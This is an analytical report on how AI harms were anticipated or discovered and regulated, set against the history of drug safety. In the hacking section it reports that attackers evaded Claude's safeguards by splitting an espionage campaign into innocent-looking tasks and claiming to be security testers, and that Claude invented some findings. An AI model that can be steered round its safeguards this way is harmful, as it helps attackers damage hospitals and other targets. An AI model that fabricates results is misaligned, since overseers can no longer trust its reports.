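The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* extends the comparison beyond January 2025 by using a language model to sort reports in the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. In an earlier version of the data, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

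The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that lacked ability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article based on the tracker, adds that driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has been involved in more incidents than all three combined.

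This shift is a problem for risk categories based on past incidents. If officials had drawn up a high-risk list in 2022 from the incident record alone, they would have concentrated on systems that make mistakes. Soon afterwards, deliberate misuse of systems that worked well became the largest source of recorded harm. The earlier incidents were a poor guide to the later ones, though this does not prove that experts would have predicted them better.

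Some of the change may reflect what people report. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. Scams also tend to repeat, so one successful method can produce many entries. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes impersonation for profit as the largest and most repetitive group among the 108 incidents that editors added between November 2025 and January 2026.

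The trend for misinformation is less clear. According to an earlier summary of the tracker, the share of incidents involving false or misleading information had risen since 2022. The newer summary mentions only fraud, and Booth reports that misinformation incidents fell in 2025.

Incidents are even harder to sort by legal category. In the tracker's earlier data, 35% of incidents were classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act and 3% as banned practices. The European Commission thought that about 20% of the incidents in the OECD's collection might involve banned practices. The two collections contain different incidents, but the gap between 3% and 20% suggests that the classifiers also interpreted the law differently.

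Experts also disagree about how to classify incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.56 for the EU risk level and 0.31 for the severity of harm, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Four of the eight language models tested matched the reviewers' final EU labels less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model matched those labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. But the team developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others.

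### Has overreliance increased?

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI (2025)* gives the common definition of overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to it when that is undesirable. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot is overrelying on it, even if nobody attacks the program. Overreliance like this is unlikely to make the news, and employees who use AI without permission have a reason to hide it.

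How harms are labelled may explain part of the gap between the 7% of researchers' risks and the 2% of incidents. Li and colleagues recorded overreliance as a harm only once, but they recorded 23 cases of "improper use", in which someone used AI for work that required professional training or had to meet industry standards, and didn't check the result properly. Some were lawyers who gave courts citations that a chatbot had invented. These lawyers clearly relied on the chatbot too much, but Li and colleagues usually recorded the harm in such court cases as damage to due process.

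Rao and colleagues' figure dates from January 2025, and it is unclear whether the share has risen since. Booth reports that incidents in the tracker's wider category, human-computer interaction, increased in 2025, but does not give their share of all incidents. Total incidents also increased, and by October they had passed the total for all of 2024. The category's share would have fallen if its incidents increased more slowly than the rest.

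The category also combines quite different harms. Booth's example of the increase is users who developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database likewise lists a June 2025 case involving ChatGPT and therapy chatbots under "overreliance and unsafe use". More cases like these would support warnings about vulnerable users, but would provide little evidence about whether office workers are losing the ability to think for themselves.

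### Blind spot or harm still to come

When recorded incidents of a harm outnumber warnings about it, experts may have overlooked the harm or mentioned it only briefly. Researchers devoted 17% of their list to malicious use, so "blind spot" seems too strong a term for them. The term fits developers better, at least judging by their model cards, and it also better fits the large number of AI-written submissions to magazines.

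When warnings outnumber incidents, the experts may be wrong, the harm may not have arrived yet, or it may already be happening in a form that incident databases do not capture. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, and Li and colleagues found one case of job loss and two of environmental harm. These numbers fit all three explanations. Both of the databases Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they may miss gradual harms such as a slow fall in hiring.

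Other kinds of evidence can sometimes separate the three. The signs of falling demand for early-career workers in Bengio's review are weak support for the warnings about jobs, but much more informative than one incident report. Electricity use can be measured directly, without relying on news reports. For overreliance, researchers could give people an assistant that is sometimes wrong, count how often they accept its mistakes, and repeat the experiment every year with similar people and tasks. If acceptance of wrong answers stayed low as people used AI more, the warnings would look exaggerated, however often they appeared in the literature.

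## Which approach named the main AI harms first?

Six AI harms are documented well enough to compare. Researchers described four of them before anyone had recorded a serious case: emotional dependence on chatbots, AI-assisted hacking, help with biological weapons, and election deepfakes. The other two, discrimination by software and sexual deepfakes, came to light because they had already hurt people.

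Existing laws already covered many of these harms. Discrimination, hacking and making biological weapons are illegal in most countries, whatever tools people use. Each lag below therefore ends at the first binding rule that specifically targets the harm when AI or similar software causes it.

### Discrimination in hiring, credit and welfare

In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had discriminated against women and applicants with non-European names. Since 1982 the school had used a computer program for its first round of selection. The program's author had designed it to reproduce the choices of the school's human selectors, and its choices matched theirs at least 90% of the time. The commission estimated that up to 60 people a year missed an interview because of their sex or origin.

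Academic warnings came after the London case had shown the basic mechanism. *Bias in Computer Systems*, a standard early account of the problem by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, appeared in 1996.

Welfare agencies repeated the mistake on a larger scale. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program to choose which childcare-benefit claims to check, and the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, since officials also demanded full repayment for small paperwork errors.

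The record for credit is more mixed. In 2019 customers complained that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men, but New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. A widely publicised incident can therefore be a false alarm too. Credit also had rules sooner, because lenders had used statistical scores for decades. US regulations of the 1970s already restricted how a score could use an applicant's age.

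The law was slow to address bias in hiring software. France had restricted purely automated judgements of people since 1978, and an EU directive created a similar right in 1995, but neither required anyone to check a program for bias. New York City adopted a law requiring yearly bias audits of hiring software in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The EU AI Act followed in 2024, with duties that start in December 2027.

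New York's law came 39 years after 1982, and enforcement began two years later. That gap overstates the neglect, because few employers used such software in the 1980s and 1990s. Measured from the Dutch program in 2013, the delay was 11 years to the AI Act and will be about 14 years by the time its duties take effect. Lack of foresight explains little of even this shorter delay.

Officials still disagree about which AI systems should count as high-risk. One government asked the European Commission to list AI that helps authorities decide on driving and firearms licences. The Commission found little evidence that such systems were high-risk and put them under observation. Two months later, when legislators gave developers broader permission to use sensitive personal data to look for bias, the European Union cited biased tools for assessing licence applications as an example of the danger. It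 treated the possibility of bias in these tools as enough to justify that permission, but not the obligations that come with a high-risk listing.

### Sexual deepfakes

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in 2017, used face-swapping software to put famous actresses into pornography. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that two years later, the Amsterdam company Deeptrace searched for deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic and that every pornographic one showed a woman. Tech Brew (2019) gives the total as 14,678 videos, up from 7,964 seven months earlier, so about 14,000 were pornographic.

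Politicians worried that faked videos would undermine democracy, and US congressional panels had met to consider the question, but the political fakes then in circulation were mostly crude edits made without AI. The people warning about deepfakes had identified the technology correctly but often misjudged who its victims would be.

Some lawmakers did respond to the recorded harm. Virginia extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to deepfakes in July 2019, and California gave victims a right to sue a few months later. These laws came quickly, within about two years of the first cases. But they left the software legal and targeted the people who made or shared the images, whom victims often cannot identify.

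Deepfake technology was also getting easier to use. In 2019 most apps needed around 250 pictures of the person, and specialists expected more convincing tools to eventually become widely available. At its peak in 2023, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. The AI Act, which EU legislators completed in 2024, required labels on deepfakes but did not ban the tools that make sexual ones. A label helps viewers who might be deceived, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

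The event that changed the law began on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made by his company's chatbot, Grok. Users of his social network X then began asking Grok to undress women in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

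The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated a higher total of just over three million sexualised images, counting those of men and children as well as women. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images, about 65% of which it judged to be sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. On 8 January X restricted image-making to paying users, and it later blocked requests to show real people in revealing clothes. When Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January, Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

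When the scandal broke, EU legislators were already considering a package to simplify the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed six weeks earlier, on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members voted by 569 to 45 on 26 March 2026 for a position that added a ban on "nudifier" systems. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the ban on 7 May, and one of them called it a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), a press release from the same day, presents the ban as protection for citizens.

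The Commission's review of incidents, which identified the same gap in the law, appeared on 20 May, almost two weeks after the deal. Its publication therefore cannot have prompted the ban, though officials may have shared its findings earlier. The evidence was old enough to have influenced the deal, since the newest incidents dated from May 2025, and several respondents to the Commission's consultation that summer had complained about AI-made nudes. But when the Commission asked governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of banned practices.

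The routine annual review of collected incidents could therefore have found this harm, but a scandal drew attention to it first. Negotiators agreed a ban a little over four months after Musk's post, and they had eight years of earlier cases to draw on.

Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Members were voting on the whole package, including the postponement of the high-risk duties, so the lower support is not evidence of doubts about the ban. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Image generators already on the market had to start marking their output as artificial by the same day.

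The ban covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. For adults, it covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. The law expressly excludes partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and both estimates of sexualised images appear to include such pictures. The ban would therefore not cover part of the abuse that led to it.

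Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping nudifier apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 2027. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites remained available that afternoon. The ten had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, commissioned this research. A check on the first day cannot show how well the ban will work, but it does show that people can remain unprotected after a law takes effect.

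### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in December 2021. They warned specifically that people who treat a chatbot as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. A year later, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed online posts by users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. They found that some users had become emotionally dependent on it and felt obliged to look after what they took to be its needs.

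The first widely reported death followed within months. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and his widow blamed the chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intense exchanges with a character on Character.AI, and his mother sued that October. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August.

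These cases do not show how often chatbots make a vulnerable person's condition worse. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death, and Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer case. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use one.

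None of the thresholds set by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covers emotional dependence. The criteria for scale and speed of harm in OpenAI's entrance test would exclude it almost automatically. But in October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, so the company could test for the harm once it chose to.

US states acted first. In May 2025, New York enacted a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. It took effect in November. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. It also requires companies to publish their procedures. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

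New York's law came a little over two years after the Belgian report, and its duties took effect two years and seven months after the report. In the EU, the Commission is monitoring companion chatbots, but the Act still has no entry for them.

### AI-assisted hacking

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 paper by 26 researchers, predicted that AI would automate the laborious parts of hacking, such as writing convincing personal messages and searching software for flaws. OpenAI began tracking cyberattacks as a danger in December 2023. The 2018 warning was early and precise by the standards of this comparison.

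In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, steal their data and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it described a September espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. The attackers got round its safeguards by splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers. Claude also invented some of its findings, including passwords that did not work.

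The company whose model the attackers used in the espionage campaign had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI did, but it first treated a model as having reached its High level in February 2026, five months after the campaign. This suggests that serious harm can begin below the ability level a company has marked as dangerous, though it does not prove that OpenAI set its level too high, because the two companies' models differ. Patient attackers can combine a moderately skilled model with ordinary hacking tools and make up for its mistakes.

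Thresholds and similar assessments have since affected releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI followed the same reasoning in September when it classed Astra as Critical.

Since then the number of recorded software flaws has risen steeply. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share is right, the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled, from under 700 of the fewer than 50,000 recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. But a recorded flaw is also one that somebody has found, and defenders would rather find it than leave it for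 a criminal. The figures are consistent with AI having helped both attackers and defenders, and they do not show which has gained more.

The AI Act's forward-looking category of models posing systemic risk described attacks like the espionage campaign before they happened, but did not stop them. The duties for these models came into force in August 2024 and applied from 2 August 2025, a few weeks before the campaign, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. One government also suggested banning AI systems intended for making malware. The Commission replied that existing laws on cybersecurity and computer crime seemed sufficient, although it will keep the question under review.

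### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a timeframe that most warnings of this kind lack, telling a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI took a similar step for ChatGPT Agent that July. Neither company claimed definite evidence that its model had reached the company's threshold for biological risk.

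No attack had been recorded beforehand, so on timing the forward-looking approach has done what its supporters want. But without a recorded attack, the lag has no starting date, and nobody can yet say whether the companies prevented a disaster or guarded against something their models could not do. It is also possible that nobody capable of an attack has tried. Amodei's forecast does not settle the matter, because it was about ability, and the main judgement that a model might have that ability came from his own company.

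*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. Of these, 77 could use the language models of mid-2025 and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the first group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the second. This is mild evidence that the alarm over the models that prompted the safeguards was false. However, so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a doubling in the success rate, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

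Logs of blocked requests could also help, if companies let outside specialists examine them. A few persistent attempts by people with materials and a plan would be strong evidence that the safeguards were needed, while even a thousand blocked questions from students would be weak evidence.

### Election deepfakes

In 2019, California gave victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue and outlawed deceptive deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. Legislators based the first law on thousands of existing videos and the second mostly on a fear of what might happen. Sexual deepfakes then multiplied, while the election law rarely applied for several years.

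Fears about AI misinformation in elections peaked before 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections. Experts and business leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk for the following two years. Some cases were alarming. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

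Studies then found less damage than people had feared. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and no sign that any had changed a result. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers identified that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive, including parodies and translations of a candidate's speeches. They argued that in many of the deceptive cases, someone could have achieved the same effect cheaply without AI.

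That last observation probably best explains why the forecast failed. A shortage of convincing fakes had never protected elections. In 2019, an ordinary video of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk, had already reached a huge audience. A threat model based on the hardest step would have focused on changing voters' minds, and better images do not help much with that.

Evidence since 2024 suggests that AI could still affect elections. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won easily, but a false withdrawal could matter in a close contest. Chatbots may also sway voters through conversation. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale,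 a larger effect than researchers usually measure for campaign advertisements. The participants had agreed to have these conversations, and most voters will not. Still, AI may influence elections more through argument than through forgery. If so, the early warnings were right that AI could harm elections but wrong about how it would do so.

Acting on these warnings also carried legal risk. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a newer and broader California law on election deepfakes because it probably violated free speech. By contrast, the US communications regulator took only 18 days after the New Hampshire calls to declare AI voices in automated calls illegal without consent. It could move fast because a 1991 law already restricted artificial voices in such calls. That category was broad enough to include deepfakes, which the legislators had not foreseen.

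### Who saw it coming, and who acted

Few of these delays happened mainly because nobody foresaw the harm. The closest case is sexual deepfakes, where public warnings began after the first victims. But researchers had counted the videos and described their targets by 2019, and EU legislators had that information when they settled for labels. The mechanism of harm in hiring software had been documented since 1988. Research on companion chatbots came before the first reported death, but neither the companies' thresholds nor any law reflected it until families sued.

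Warnings about hacking and biological weapons led to action much sooner than warnings about loneliness or discrimination, partly because the researchers who raised them worked at or close to AI companies and could write their concerns into company policy. People who studied loneliness or discrimination had no comparable access. Another reason is that a company can test whether a model finds software flaws and then delay its release, while it is harder to test how six months of conversation affects an unhappy teenager.

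Backward-looking categories tended to catch harms to identifiable people who could complain once they knew what had happened, but caught them late, often only after a scandal. Forward-looking categories did best where lack of skill had been the main obstacle to harm, because a more capable model removes that obstacle. They did worse with elections, where harm depended on how voters responded. Six famous cases are too few to estimate a rate for either kind of error, and they leave out forgotten warnings.

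The table lists the answers to the four questions. Where a law took effect after it was adopted or entered into force, the lag to the later date is in brackets.

| Harm | Named before serious harm? | First serious harm | First binding rule aimed at it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | No | London medical school, from 1982 | New York City, 2021 | 39 years (41) |
| Sexual deepfakes: images | No | 2017 | Virginia, 2019 | About 2 years |
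| Sexual deepfakes: tools, in the EU | By 2019, after the first cases | 2017 | Regulation 2026/1744 | Almost 9 years (9) |
| Dependence on chatbots and self-harm | Yes, by researchers in 2021 and 2022 | Death reported in March 2023 | New York State, 2025 | 2 years 2 months (2 years 7 months) |
| AI-assisted hacking | Yes, by researchers in 2018 | Campaigns of mid-2025 | EU AI Act, 2024 | None (at most weeks) |
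| Help with biological weapons | Yes, by researchers and companies | None recorded | EU AI Act, 2024 | Cannot yet be scored |
| Election deepfakes | Yes, by researchers and politicians before 2020 | Slovakia, 2023, though its effect is unproven | California, 2019, within the state only | None in California; 18 days for US automated calls |

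## How have unexpected drug harms been found?

The record of AI incidents is short, and several cases are unresolved. Drug regulators have a much longer record. In response to disasters, they began requiring tests before sale in the 1930s, to anticipate harm, and also began collecting doctors' reports of harm in the 1960s.

### A poisoning and the first safety tests

In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity before sending out 633 shipments. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 patients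 (*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*), many of them children with sore throats.

The company did not know about this harm, but medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. A few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal, but US law did not require any tests, and selling a toxic medicine was legal. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Patients had already drunk about six of the 240 gallons, and the inspectors recovered the rest.

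A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history. The deaths led Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about nine months after the first shipments. The law required companies to show that any new drug was safe before they sold it, although Congress could have just banned diethylene glycol from medicines. It therefore also covered poisons nobody had yet encountered, even though the evidence for it was a recorded harm.

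### What Frances Kelsey acted on

Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill on the European market since about 1957. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier, because her supervisors expected an easy case. Kelsey later described the review in an oral history for the FDA. None of the first objections concerned birth defects.

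The chemist reviewing the application found unresolved problems and some mistakes in Merrell's translations from German. The pharmacologist suspected that thalidomide's apparent safety in animals might depend on how much of the drug they absorbed. Kelsey found the clinical evidence poor. Merrell made glowing claims for the pill, but many of its roughly 30 doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. The reviewers told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and they found more deficiencies when the company sent more information.

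Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed nerve symptoms in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for months. This seemed a strange effect for a sleeping pill. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within a few months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Doctors had recently learned that some other drugs, including an antibiotic and certain hormones given to prevent miscarriage, could injure fetuses or newborns. So she asked what happened when women took thalidomide throughout pregnancy. Merrell had studied only its use in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more research.

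Merrell's representative argued that any problem with a drug as widely used as thalidomide would have shown up by then. European doctors were already seeing more babies with missing or shortened limbs, but they had not connected the defects with the drug. One investigator, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen a similar increase. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. But Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States. He reasoned that if it were the cause, there would be cases all over the country, so he discounted the Cincinnati cluster.

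On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey recalled being "very surprised". None of the reviewers had described this danger, but Kelsey had noticed that nobody had the data to rule out harm. Because the law required Merrell to prove the drug was safe, she could keep it off the market until somebody had that data, without having to prove it was dangerous.

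The protection was incomplete because Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. It had told many of them that they did not need to bother much with records. FDA investigators linked ten affected births to these supplies and at least seven to pills obtained abroad. Companies had sold the drug in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, and a common estimate is that more than 10,000 children were born with defects.

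After years of arguing over drug reform, Congress passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Under the FDA's 1963 rules on trials, a company also had to submit chemical and animal data before giving a new drug to people, name the doctors running its trials, and report alarming side effects at once. Other countries concentrated on catching harms that tests had missed. Britain launched its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, asking doctors to report suspected reactions on a yellow form, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries in 1968.

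Requiring proof for every drug also delays the safe ones. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year by more than half, without noticeably improving the ones that did. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries. Nobody has settled how much of the decline the law caused, but delaying a drug harms the patients it would have helped, and they are much harder to identify than the victims of thalidomide.

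### How much testing before sale misses

Most trials that decide whether a drug is approved enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. By the rule of three, if a side effect doesn't appear in a trial of 1,000 people, its rate could still be up to 3 in 1,000. A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in a trial of that size, but would affect about 200 people if a million took the drug.

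*Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a library post by katheride, summarizes a 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues. They followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Regulators or companies took new safety action on 71 of them, or 32%. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

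A boxed warning tells doctors about a drug's risk but lets them keep prescribing it, whereas a withdrawal usually means that no warning could make the risk acceptable. Only three of the 222 medicines were withdrawn for safety reasons, so the tests seem to have kept out most drugs that were too dangerous to sell. They were much worse at revealing every serious effect of the drugs that passed.

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated route, which accepts early evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of safety events after approval, and those approved close to a regulatory deadline had 1.9 times the rate. Hurried reviewers may miss more, although difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so end up near the deadline.

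*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a newer study, reports safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, with a median delay of 2.2 years. This rate is higher than the 32% found by Downing and colleagues largely because the newer study defines a safety event more broadly. It includes additions to the ordinary warnings on a label, which Downing and colleagues left out. Counting only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals gives at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. Counts of AI incidents similarly depend on what an editor accepts.

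The longest record of the most serious cases is Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched regulators' files and the medical literature for prescription medicines withdrawn for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Deaths contributed to the withdrawal in 114 cases.

| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
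|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Doctors have become quicker to report reactions to newer drugs. But among drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time from first report to withdrawal, and faster reporting did not lead to faster action. Much of the delay can therefore remain despite better incident reporting if officials are slow to decide. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* gives a shorter median of about one year between first report and withdrawal, so the delay also depends on which drugs and countries a study covers.

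### What animals can predict

Companies test drugs on animals before the first human trial, partly to find harms that trials are too small or too short to reveal. Harry Olson and colleagues published the best-known check on these tests in 2000, using records from 12 companies on 150 compounds that had caused 221 kinds of toxicity in people. According to *Animal to human translation*, a later review, at least one animal species had shown the same toxicity in 71% of cases. Rodents had shown it in 43%, and other species, such as dogs and monkeys, in 63%. The review also describes a Japanese study of 142 approved drugs, in which animal data could have predicted only 48% of 1,256 reactions.

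Olson's 71% is the share of harms in people for which a match was found in animals. It is often quoted as the accuracy of animal tests, a reading that *Are animal models predictive for humans?* disputes at length. The figure does not measure how often a harm in animals would be a false alarm for people, so a test that declared every drug toxic would score 100%.

*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) applied a better measure, the likelihood ratio, to 7,565 drugs. This is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of harm. Suppose one drug in ten causes a certain reaction in people, so the odds are 1 to 9. If animals show the reaction and the ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 9 and the probability rises from 10% to 53%. If the ratio is 1, the probability stays at 10%.

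For conventional drugs, the ratio was 21.5 for constipation and 16.1 for a shortage of certain white blood cells, so finding either in animals is strong evidence of the same effect in humans. The ratio was low for fatigue, which animals cannot report, and only 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity", a vague label for liver damage. Psychiatric effects made up 5.4% of human reports for these drugs but less than 1% of animal findings. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities*, an earlier analysis of 108 cancer drugs, also found that animal studies captured neurological, psychiatric, skin, lung and heart effects poorly.

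A negative animal result was far less informative. Liu and Fan found that, for most reactions, not seeing the reaction in animals barely lowered the odds of seeing it in people. They also summarise a study of 182 drugs in which 86% of negative animal findings were followed by no such toxicity in the clinic. The two findings are compatible because that percentage depends on how common the toxicity is. If only 14% of drugs cause it, always predicting safety, without looking at animal results, will be right 86% of the time.

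Rats cannot report fatigue, so animal tests of a drug can miss it. People who set capability thresholds for AI should expect their tests to have similar gaps. If a test finds no dangerous ability in a model, the model may be safe, or the test may be unable to detect the ability.

### How reports become a signal

A regulator's database may contain millions of reports, most about known reactions or illnesses the patient would have had anyway. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed a simple way to sort them, using Britain's Yellow Card data. For each drug and reaction, the method checks whether the reaction makes up a larger share of that drug's reports than of the reports for all other drugs.

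The European Medicines Agency's 2006 consultation draft, *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods*, gives an example for a fictional drug.

| | Reports of nausea | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 15 | *b* = 85 | 100 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 5,000 | *d* = 95,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

(*a*/(*a* + *b*)) / (*c*/(*c* + *d*)) = (15/100) / (5,000/100,000) = 0.15/0.05 = 3

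Nausea makes up three times as large a share of reports for the new drug as for the other drugs. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 1.9 to 4.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from chance, was at least 4. Here the statistic is about 21, so the result easily qualifies as a signal.

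A signal is only a reason to look further, because the ratio does not measure risk. Suppose two drugs each have a million users and ten reports of liver failure. The first drug also has 90 reports of other reactions, and the second has 990. If liver failure makes up 1% of reports for all other drugs, the first drug has a ratio of 10 and the second a ratio of 1, although they seem equally dangerous to the liver.

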